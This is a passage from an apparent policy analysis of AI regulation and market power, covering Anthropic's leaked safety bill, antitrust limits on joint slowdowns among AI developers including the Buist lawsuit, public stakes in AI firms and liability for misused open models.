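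Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, so she would profit from stricter requirements. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) she points out that the accord does not define who may audit or what independence requires. Two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor might examine controls it helped design. She also warns against making audits so expensive that smaller firms cannot take part.

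The accord could protect the largest developers if it became law. Its final paragraph says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and by then the six companies would have chosen the auditors and written the first standards. Associated Press reporters found that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. A law that required the same steps of developers of every size would cost the signers little and newcomers much more.

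Khan and Gebru objected to the self-policing but did not say that the accord would exclude start-ups. Open-weights advocates had less reason to object, since two of their largest corporate allies had shaped the accord. David Sacks, who had defended open source against Anthropic, compared the meeting to Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference that designed the post-war financial system.

Meta's authorship of the voluntary accord also complicates the idea that large developers want rules to keep out competitors. According to the Patriot Post column, Meta's open models make it the company most exposed to a federal approval process. The accord would help Meta if it made Congress less likely to pass a licensing law. Meta could therefore have drafted the accord entirely out of self-interest without wanting to burden smaller rivals.

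### The Anthropic bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main provisions. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluator would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

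The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. The journalist Shakeel Hashim objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) that evaluators could certify themselves under the draft, while the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price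 point".

Cheap audits are bad for safety, but small developers can afford them more easily. If the government instead licensed a few demanding evaluators, their audits would be more informative but also more expensive, and newcomers might have to wait behind OpenAI and Google to be audited. A legislature could keep the higher standard without excluding small firms by paying for their audits or charging each developer in proportion to its revenue.

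The rules for the court could favour large developers more directly. Hashim reports that a judge would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Blocking a model with 300 million users would disrupt far more people than blocking a newcomer's model with 30,000, so a judge applying this test might find it easier to block the newcomer's model. A large company could also spend more on lawyers and expert witnesses.

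In other respects the draft would leave officials little room to protect incumbents. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. That makes it hard for large developers to capture the department, but only Congress could improve the rules, by passing a new act. The draft would also override some state laws.

The critics Hashim and Stanciuc quote are mainly safety advocates, not members of the three groups. Their complaint that a company was trying to choose its own supervision resembles what Khan and Gebru said about the accord. The three groups' earlier positions suggest that they would disagree with one another over the details. Libertarians who distrust licensing might like the court hearing, while ethics critics such as Amba Kak, who warned against checkbox certification, would have good reason to dislike evaluators who certify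 themselves.

In its June framework, Anthropic had called for governments to have the power to block dangerous models, and for fines that rose with a company's global revenue. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft bill put those ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people who circulate a bill show what they would settle for. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

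### What a company's support proves

Critics often treat a large developer's support for a rule as proof that the rule serves it. To make this point, Andreessen borrowed a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed in 1983 that bans on Sunday alcohol sales had the support of both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally when the shops were shut. The comparison explains how a rule can have sincere and selfish supporters at once, but it doesn't show which kind a particular company is or whether the rule is bad.

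A large developer's support for a safety rule may be only weak evidence that the rule protects it from competition. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all proposed rules would protect large developers, and that the developers support 60 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the rest. If they support a rule, the chance that it protects them rises only from 50 to 60 per cent. The evidence would be strong only if large developers rarely supported rules that did not protect them. But a company may support a rule that gives it no protection because its staff fear a catastrophe, because it wants to avoid a stricter law, or because it already meets the standard and wants a careless competitor to meet it too.

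Large developers have also opposed many safety rules. OpenAI and Meta fought SB 1047. In November 2025 a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Earlier that year Meta refused to sign the European code of practice for complying with the AI Act, though Mistral, a much smaller company, signed it. Meta's refusal is hard to explain if the code mainly protects big companies from small ones.

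A large developer's opposition to a rule doesn't settle whether the rule protects it, either. Google and Facebook lobbied against parts of the GDPR, and both gained market share relative to smaller vendors when it took effect. A rule can cost a large company money and still cost its competitors more. The company may not foresee this, or may prefer a smaller share of a market without the rule.

A company's position on particular clauses is more informative than its position on a whole bill. CSIS found that the laws which passed mostly require developers to write and publish safety plans, as the leading companies already did. Legislators removed requirements for outside audits from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act amid opposition from industry, although Illinois kept one in its own law. The audit requirements would have given outsiders the most power over the largest developers. But an audit is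 also a fixed cost that a large firm could use against a small one, so a company that wanted a barrier to entry should have fought to keep the requirement.

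## May competing developers agree to slow down?

Governments impose audits, licences and thresholds. In September 2026 Dario Amodei also asked for an antitrust waiver so that Anthropic and its competitors could agree among themselves to slow development. American law already leaves competitors room to write a common safety test. But an agreement to limit how capable their models become, or how fast they improve, could well be illegal, and good intentions would be a poor defence. Antitrust progressives and Trump's officials both attacked the request, though they favour different alternatives.

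### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that decides alone to delay a model does not violate it. A literal reading would outlaw most business contracts, since a promise to sell goods to one customer keeps those goods from others. Courts therefore forbid only unreasonable restraints.

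US courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition. The plaintiff shows, for example, that the agreement raised prices. The defendants may answer that it also gave customers a better product, and the plaintiff may reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same improvement.

A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the justification because they are so reliably harmful. Price-fixing is the best known, and agreements to limit output are another. Suppose two mills each sell 100 tonnes of flour at $10 a tonne. If they agree to sell only 80 tonnes each and the price rises to $14, each mill takes in $1,120 instead of $1,000 while selling less flour.

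In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might treat a joint pause as illegal per se, because it is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se. The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games colleges could televise. The Court made an exception and applied the rule of reason, because a league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things, but it still struck down the limit. AI developers would struggle to claim the same exception, since each can build a model without the others.

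Developers could argue that a slowdown does not limit output, because customers could use existing models as much as they liked and only the improvements would come later. But officials have also pursued agreements to delay improvements. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete at cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would say their case is different because they would be delaying a danger rather than a public benefit. A judge may find that difference persuasive, but it concerns the motive for the agreement more than its effect on competition.

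### Why safety is a hard defence

The most difficult precedent for the developers is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would tempt engineers to cut corners and lead to unsafe buildings.

In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court held that competitors can't justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. It called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court did not decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous, and it left Congress to determine whether an industry is too dangerous for ordinary competition.

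The usual case for a joint slowdown, that competition makes companies skimp on safety, is close to the engineers' argument. It also resembles the case for an ordinary cartel. In the hypothetical race between two developers, each earned more if both were careful than if both rushed. The same would be true of two price-fixers, with "charge a high price" in place of "be careful". A judge could not distinguish the two agreements by the companies' profits. He would have to look at how each agreement affected everyone else, and *Professional Engineers* limits how much of that he may count.

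However, the Court also said in that decision that ethical rules can sometimes promote competition, in which case the rule of reason applies. A hospital buying an AI model, for example, can't easily tell whether an intruder could trick it into revealing patients' records. If developers agreed on a test and published the results, buyers could compare models on safety, and the developers would have to compete on it. The Court reasoned similarly in 1999 when it declined to condemn a dental association's limits on advertising without a fuller inquiry, because patients find it hard to judge dentists.

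This defence works best when the customer is the person at risk, but most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have bought anything from the developer. Felstead suggests that courts might be more lenient because the danger is so large and falls mainly on people who aren't customers. But courts usually look for benefits in the market where competition has suffered, and it is hard to count preventing a pandemic as a benefit in that market.

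A company's lawyers may advise against an agreement even if they expect to win in court. Successful antitrust plaintiffs receive three times their losses. Suppose that 30 million people subscribe to chatbots, and a court finds that a slowdown reduced the value of each subscription by $1 a month for a year. The loss would be $360 million and the award $1.08 billion, and the plaintiffs may collect all of it from a single defendant. State attorneys general can also sue when federal officials choose not to. In an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warned that fear of such cases may deter developers from testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources, even where the benefit is clear.

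### A shared test or a joint limit

Under a shared testing standard, developers agree on how to measure a danger, such as how much a model helps a beginner make a pathogen. Each developer then decides independently how to respond to the results. A developer with a better safety team can pass the tests and release its model sooner, so customers still benefit from competition.

Under a joint limit, developers promise not to release, or not to train, any model above a certain level of ability. They might instead cap how much their models improve in a year. A developer that is ready early has to wait for the others, and a customer who wants a better model cannot get one from any of them.

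Several arrangements fall between these two. Felstead discusses a scheme from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on it and notifies its competitors, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes when the developers have reduced the danger to an agreed level. The scheme has voluntary and binding versions, and Felstead finds that the more binding versions carry more legal risk. The table applies his reasoning to these versions and to the simpler cases.

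| Arrangement | What a developer gives up | Likely risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One developer pauses by itself | Its own sales | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers share a test but decide separately | Its choice of test | Usually modest, under the rule of reason |
| Each signs its own contract with one auditor, who can trigger pauses | Control over when it pauses | Uncertain |
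| All promise to pause when one member's model fails | The right to release while a competitor is in trouble | High, possibly illegal per se |
| All accept a cap on ability or on the pace of improvement | The right to be better than the others | High, possibly illegal per se |
| A statute orders them to stop | Nothing by agreement | Little, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Using a common auditor would not remove the antitrust risk, even though the developers would sign nothing with each other. One developer's failed test would still keep another's product off the market, and courts can infer a conspiracy from separate contracts. In 2015 an appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among five book publishers, each of which had signed its own agreement with Apple to sell e-books.

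Felstead points out that a pause is more likely to hold if the developers commit themselves, notify one another, let someone check and punish whoever cheats. A plaintiff would use those same features to prove that an agreement existed. A vague understanding would be harder to prosecute, but it would also be less effective at slowing a race.

The second of Amodei's three steps could mean either kind of agreement. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei added that pacing means giving companies enough time to make models safe and outside evaluators a chance to confirm it, not halting training or technical progress. If "unchecked" means untested, a developer that tests well could still move faster than its competitors. But if the companies had to agree on a maximum speed, their agreement would be much closer to that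 of the car makers. Amodei acknowledged that some of the more useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging".

### From the request to the lawsuit

The idea had circulated for months. In a June essay, the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm on the effects of AI, wrote that the company expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Felstead's article was a response to that essay.

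According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July that would exempt AI laboratories from antitrust law when they shared information about threats. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. An exemption for threat information would not have authorised a slowdown, because laboratories can warn each other about a new cyberattack without delaying a product.

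Amodei published his essay on 12 September. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) summarises the legal part: Amodei thought that government mediation would help and that certain conversations about safety would need a narrow waiver. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

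Constantin also noticed that Europe has "nobody to ask" for a waiver. Until 2004, companies could notify the European Commission of an agreement and request an individual exemption. Now they have to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions in the EU treaty, which include passing a fair share of the benefit to consumers. An American waiver would not protect Google or OpenAI from a case in Brussels, and a slowdown would affect European customers as much as American ones.

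On 14 September Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. He wrote that pacing was not the same as stopping (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been talking with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). His statement meant that the talks had begun before Amodei publicly asked for a waiver.

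Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, spoke at Georgetown University that same Tuesday. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) described his remarks as the first public sign of how the Trump administration viewed the idea. Ferguson did not name Anthropic, and he said that his opinion was personal and that the president would set AI policy. But he said that when companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they wanted barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers.

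Three days later the companies had a lawsuit to answer.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four consumers filed the suit in federal court in northern California on 18 September. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, of agreeing to slow improvements to their competing products. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers, who would get worse service for their money than they would under competition. The plaintiffs want to represent a wider class of customers and seek triple damages, an order to stop the conduct and a jury trial.

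According to Stan, the plaintiffs' complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, and contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer, Altman's reply as the acceptance and Lehane's statement as the confirmation. They point out that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to do anything. They also argue that the companies' request for a waiver shows they knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without permission shows they intended to.

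The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety fears are fake. They don't need to, because under *Professional Engineers* a sincere belief that competition is dangerous does not excuse restraining it. They could also cite Amodei's written claim that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was explaining why a company can't slow down alone, but a plaintiff's lawyer would read it as a reason for competitors to stop competing.

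These statements are still weak evidence of the alleged agreement. Amodei said some coordination would need government support, which suggests he did not think he already had a deal. Altman may have meant that OpenAI would slow down on its own. Lehane confirmed discussions about safety, but they could have been only about a shared test. None of these remarks mentions a maximum speed, a date or a model that anyone promised to withhold.

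Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required an antitrust complaint to contain facts that make an agreement plausible, beyond the fact that competitors behaved alike. Public statements can help meet that standard. In 2016 a federal judge allowed passengers to proceed with a claim that four U.S. airlines had agreed to limit the number of seats they flew, partly because executives kept praising "capacity discipline" in public. Southwest and American later settled for a total of $60 million without admitting wrongdoing. But in a case about baggage fees, another judge ruled for Delta and AirTran after years of evidence-gathering, because the airlines' public remarks were just as consistent with independent decisions. The *Buist* plaintiffs might therefore survive a motion to dismiss and still lose unless they find stronger evidence in the companies' files.

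Proving harm is also difficult. The consumers sued six days after the essay, before anyone could easily have measured a slowdown. To win damages, they would have to show how good the models would have been without one and what subscribers would have paid for the difference. An injunction requires only a threat of harm, so their claim for one is stronger. Anthropic's pause in general releases, reported at the end of November, may give the plaintiffs an actual delay to cite, but they would still have to connect it to a promise made to a competitor.

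Using the waiver request as evidence of guilt could also give the next company with a doubtful plan a reason not to ask for permission. The First Amendment broadly protects companies that petition the government, even jointly and for selfish reasons, so the request can't be unlawful in itself. The plaintiffs' better argument is about what the companies did while the request was unanswered.

No news outlet appears to have reported a ruling by early December 2026, and the allegations remain unproven.

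### Who opposed the waiver, and why

Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute made the antitrust progressives' objection in the *Washington Monthly* on 7 October. They called the request a ruse, but offered a way for the companies to structure AI safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They evidently think that developers can discuss safety under existing law, and regard the talks as a substitute for a government willing to act.

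David Sacks had also told the companies they needed no permission to slow down. The Patriot Post introduced its column on regulatory capture by similarly demanding that the companies stop pretending the law has to give way "so you can form a cartel". But Sacks wanted each company to decide for itself, while Hanley and Rao are waiting for officials to lead.

The *Buist* suit makes Sacks's advice harder to follow than it sounds. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, which is roughly what Sacks had advised. The plaintiffs now cite that remark as evidence that OpenAI knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. A company that wants to slow down alone would be wiser to do so without publicly answering a competitor's invitation.

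The Trump administration's other recorded complaint was about exclusion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* uses business slang for making a market hard to enter. Law360 describes the companies as seeking "a broad exemption" that would let them coordinate a slowdown, while Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations, so the dispute may partly be about different requests. Someone could oppose an exemption for a joint limit on the pace of development without opposing one for sharing test results, because the two would have very different effects.

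Critics told NPR that a slowdown among the largest AI companies could consolidate their power just as many others were trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*).

The scholar Dave Karpf objects to who would be in charge. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes harm more likely, and calls the current race for customers and investors' money a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. But he does not think the industry can restrain itself. Karpf (2026) writes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about the danger, but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

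AI ethics critics had made related arguments about self-regulation. Timnit Gebru attacked "self-policing" on 1 October. She was discussing liability, not antitrust law, but her argument would also apply to a slowdown that the companies ran themselves. Tim Scott, writing in Truthout before Amodei asked for the waiver, accepted that coordinated restraint might be necessary and asked who would decide when it began. Scott's position leaves more room for a publicly run slowdown than Sacks's does.

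The table asks whether each objection would still apply if a statute ordered the slowdown and the companies agreed to nothing.

| Critic | Main objection | Would it apply to a slowdown ordered by law? |
|---|---|---|
| Hanley and Rao | The request for an exemption is a ruse | Probably not, if the government led it |
| David Sacks | Companies can slow down without permission | He would probably object, but to the regulation |
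| Andrew Ferguson | New rules plus an exemption would shield incumbents | Partly, if the law raised barriers to entry |
| Critics in NPR's report | The leaders would gain while others try to catch up | Yes, if it also held back the others |
| Karpf | The industry can't restrain itself | No, if the penalties were serious |

Ferguson and the critics in NPR's report give much the same reason, which is also progressives' usual complaint about incumbents. Sacks agrees with Hanley and Rao that the companies don't need a waiver, but he would disagree with them once someone proposed a law. Karpf reaches the same conclusion as all of them but accepts more of Amodei's diagnosis than most do.

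### When a slowdown would protect the leaders

Whether a slowdown excludes competitors depends on which developers it binds. Suppose the leading models gain 10 points a month on some test, and a challenger 30 points behind improves at the same speed. If the leaders agree among themselves to gain only 5 points a month and the challenger keeps its pace, it catches up in six months. Such a pact would help the leaders' competitors, though customers of the leaders would be worse off.

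Now suppose a law limits everyone to 5 points a month. The challenger stays 30 points behind, but gaining 30 points now takes six months instead of three, so the leaders' head start in time doubles.

So a private agreement among the leaders would not obviously keep others out, whatever its other faults. The combination that alarmed Ferguson is more dangerous, because an antitrust exemption would let the leaders slow down together while regulation stopped others from passing them. Amodei's proposals include both, though he asked governments to hold Anthropic's competitors to the same standards partly because a slowdown that leaves out a reckless competitor does little for safety.

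Without such a law, the leaders could benefit from a pact that limited only releases. They could keep improving models in private, sign up customers, and resume releases with a larger lead. A limit on training would prevent this, but outsiders would have to inspect the training to know whether the leaders complied. A fixed cap on ability would treat challengers better than a limit on the pace of progress, because they could reach the cap while the leaders waited.

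### Cooperation without a waiver

Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Miller says several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

Most of the experts on a panel consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, took a similar view. The Chamber asked them whether cooperation on safety needed special protection from antitrust law. The replies in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) are anonymous and not tallied. The most common answer was that Congress should not pass an exemption but that guidance from the agencies would be useful. At least one expert would consider an exemption for explicit coordination, fearing a slippery slope without one. Another thought agency guidance safer than a statute because officials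 can amend or withdraw it when the technology changes.

Companies can seek guidance through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers say whether they currently intend to challenge a proposed plan. In April 2020 the department took only days to clear a plan by medical suppliers to coordinate deliveries of masks and other equipment with the government. But that plan was meant to get more goods to hospitals, whereas a slowdown would give customers fewer improvements. The department considers only proposed conduct, so Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could not use a letter to get approval for talks they had already held. A letter also would not bind a state attorney general or the consumers in *Buist*.

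The FTC can issue advisory opinions on similar terms, but its chair has told everyone to be "deeply suspicious" of the developers who would be asking. One of the Chamber's experts favoured business review letters but wished for more confidence in "today's antitrust agencies". Another stressed the need for prompt replies.

Felstead wants the two agencies to cover safety agreements in general guidance, and to say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The agencies have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked for protection for AI laboratories that cooperate on safety. In an earlier article, published in Lawfare in March, he suggested that Congress could create safe harbours, which protect conduct that meets set conditions, or copy the exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. The 2015 cybersecurity law is a useful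 model partly because it protects the exchange of warnings and technical defences but not price-fixing or dividing up a market. A similar AI law could cover test results and newly discovered dangers without covering release dates. Felstead says he does not want a general exemption for AI companies.

#### Standards bodies

One member of the Chamber's panel thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Mills reported that OpenAI called on 21 September for US-led international technical standards, which would fit this approach. A public process lets smaller developers and outside experts see a test before the industry adopts it.

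It does not stop large companies from packing the meeting with their supporters. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring heard that the National Fire Protection Association might approve plastic pipe in its model code, which many governments copied into law. They argued that plastic was a fire hazard, and they recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed. A jury awarded a plastic-pipe maker $3.8 million in damages, before tripling, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel makers' campaign was not protected lobbying. Another of the Chamber's experts had this sort of history in mind when warning of anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

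A 2004 statute reduces the damages a standards organisation may face if it notifies the government and follows open procedures, but does not extend that protection to the companies taking part. Those companies would still need to discuss only tests and decide separately about their own products.

#### Talks that a government runs

In the structured talks that Hanley and Rao propose, an official could end a discussion that turned to prices or release dates, and a public record would let excluded competitors see what the companies said. But officials can't grant antitrust immunity by themselves. In a 1940 case, oil companies defended a scheme to raise petrol prices by saying that federal employees had known of it and approved. The Supreme Court answered that only the procedure Congress had laid down could have protected them. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't grant immunity either,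 because it is a voluntary promise and a president's signature on it does not amend the Sherman Act.

Congress created such a procedure in the Defense Production Act, which lets the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors to meet a threat to national defence. A government representative chairs the meetings where the companies develop the agreement, the antitrust agencies attend, and a full transcript is kept. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would serve the purpose. Companies that follow the agreement in good faith have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones like *Buist*. The government used this power for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. Whether slower AI development would qualify is uncertain, since the law exists mainly to increase the supply of things the country needs. Even so, its safeguards show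 what conditions a waiver could include.

#### A law that orders the slowdown

Felstead considers direct regulation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop at a certain level of model ability, they would not need to agree with each other. One of the Chamber's experts also wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. Lina Khan has also asked for new legislation, although she has not endorsed a cap on what models can do.

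In November Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation. A law that set the pace of development would remove most of the antitrust problem, but it could again let incumbents write their own rules. Since a 1961 Supreme Court decision about railways that campaigned against lorries, competitors have been largely free to lobby together for laws that hurt their rivals. Four developers that are not allowed to agree privately to limit the pace of development may therefore jointly ask Congress to impose the same limit on everyone.

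## Where the three groups part: remedies, liability and state law

All three groups would distrust a law written by the largest developers, but they disagree about what should replace those companies' control, who should pay when a downloaded model does harm, whether Congress should override state laws, and whether some AI should exist at all.

### Break up the companies, regulate them or compete with them

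The Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) combines most of the remedies that antitrust progressives favour. The institute wanted enforcers to make companies that had abused a monopoly sell parts of their business, especially parts that posed a serious conflict of interest, such as the cloud. It also wanted regulators to treat cloud computing as a public utility, much as Narechania and Sitaraman propose, and the government to invest in public computing and open-source AI.

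Utility rules and forced sales both address the same conflict of interest. Suppose a cloud company rents processors to an outside developer for $2 an hour and supplies its own model-builders at an internal price of $1. A regulator enforcing equal treatment would have to find the internal price, decide whether lower costs justify it, and check again the next year. If the company had to sell its cloud, there would be no internal price to check. But it might fight the sale in court for years, and any savings from running the two businesses together would be lost.

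The AI Now Institute goes further in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, suggesting that the government could keep cloud companies out of the market for AI models or bar chip designers from investing in AI developers. AI Now would set these limits in advance, whereas the Open Markets Institute tied break-ups to proof of misconduct.

The boundaries AI Now proposes could deprive open-weights advocates of some of their sponsors. A rule that kept cloud companies out of the model market would have stopped Amazon from building its open model, Ergo. In 2024 Garry Tan of Y Combinator made a much milder request, asking the US government to stop the largest firms from favouring their own services.

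Copyright divides the groups too. The Open Markets Institute wants developers to get permission before they train on anyone's work, but Google can afford to pay publishers for their archives more easily than a start-up or a university can. The institute also wants open-source developers to disclose their training data, and copyright holders could use those disclosures to identify whom to sue.

The groups come closest to agreeing on public computing. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter on open weights asked the government to expand start-ups' access to computing power, and the Open Markets Institute wants public facilities to give priority to start-ups and researchers. But if the government paid for start-ups to rent servers from Amazon and Microsoft, it would increase those companies' revenue, and if it built its own data centres, it would still have to buy chips, probably from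 Nvidia.

### Public shares in AI companies

Nolan (2026) reports in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* that President Trump surprised reporters in June 2026 by suggesting that the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders had his own plan for a public fund that would own AI shares. By July, analysts on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026), were discussing a possible deal with OpenAI.

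This idea split the antitrust progressives. Elizabeth Wilkins, Lina Khan's former chief of staff at the FTC, and Todd Tucker defended it in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026). They treat ownership as a way for the public to influence what a handful of companies do to work and public debate. They point out that many governments in Europe and Asia own shares in large firms, and that the US government's 10 per cent stake in the chip maker Intel is now worth five times what it paid. They criticise Trump for making such deals with almost no public discussion.

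The Open Markets Institute disagrees. In November 2026 its newsletter, *The Corner Newsletter* (2026), called government stakes in AI corporations "fundamentally unworkable". A year earlier, *The Corner Newsletter* (2025) had called Trump's strategy of taking stakes in companies critical to national security "geared to fail".

One strong objection is that the government, as a shareholder, would want the company to make money. If it owned half of a company worth $1 trillion, and an antitrust case reduced the company's value by 10 per cent, the public would lose $50 billion on its shares. Officials would have a reason not to bring the case. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, an essay on the site of the security expert Bruce Schneier, cites Norway as a warning, arguing that its public fund's large stakes in oil companies have made the government slower to act on climate change.

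Non-voting shares would bring in money but give the public no say, and the government would still gain from higher profits. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) therefore asks which forms of ownership distribute AI's gains and which strengthen oversight.

Libertarians also oppose public stakes, because they object to the state's power over companies. The Cato Institute (2026) describes Sanders's plan to take half the stock of major firms as confiscation. It also doubts that any deal would be voluntary when the government decides on a company's contracts and permits. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) argues against political control of AI in general. David Sacks called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The Open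 Markets Institute and its usual opponents could therefore oppose the same bill.

### If the boom ends

The choice of remedies would become urgent in a crash. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a bust like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, about a quarter of American railway mileage went into bankruptcy, and J. P. Morgan and other financiers combined many of the failed lines into larger systems.

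AI could follow the same course because its developers owe so much to their suppliers. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2026), given to the Senate in June, Sarah Myers West of AI Now lists OpenAI's commitments to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon. If OpenAI could not pay, its suppliers would lose some of the revenue they had borrowed against. Microsoft and Amazon have other income and could buy the failing firms cheaply. American merger law might help them, since a company can defend a purchase by showing that its target would otherwise collapse and that no less harmful buyer exists.

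No bust had come by early December 2026, but the critics were already preparing for one. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* recommends unwinding the companies' investments in one another, so that one company's failure doesn't spread. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Matthew Sherer of the Open Markets Institute urges politicians to refuse bailouts. West thinks a bailout has arguably begun, and cites a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. That would keep Amazon and Google from taking control of the developers, but libertarians would object even more strongly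 than they do to public shares.

### Who pays when a downloaded model does harm

Suppose a company publishes a model, a hobbyist removes its safeguards and posts the altered copy, and a thief uses that copy to steal $50 million from a bank's customers. The thief is clearly to blame but may be impossible to find, and the hobbyist can't pay, so the company that trained the model may be the only one worth suing.

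Open-weights advocates such as Ramaswamy and Perault would pursue the thief, because the developer can't control what strangers do with a published model. AI ethics critics put more responsibility on the developer, and the experts whose statement AI Now published in 2023 would not let it use a disclaimer to avoid that responsibility. A disclaimer would not protect the developer much in this example anyway, because it is a term between the developer and whoever downloads the model, and the bank's customers never agreed to it.

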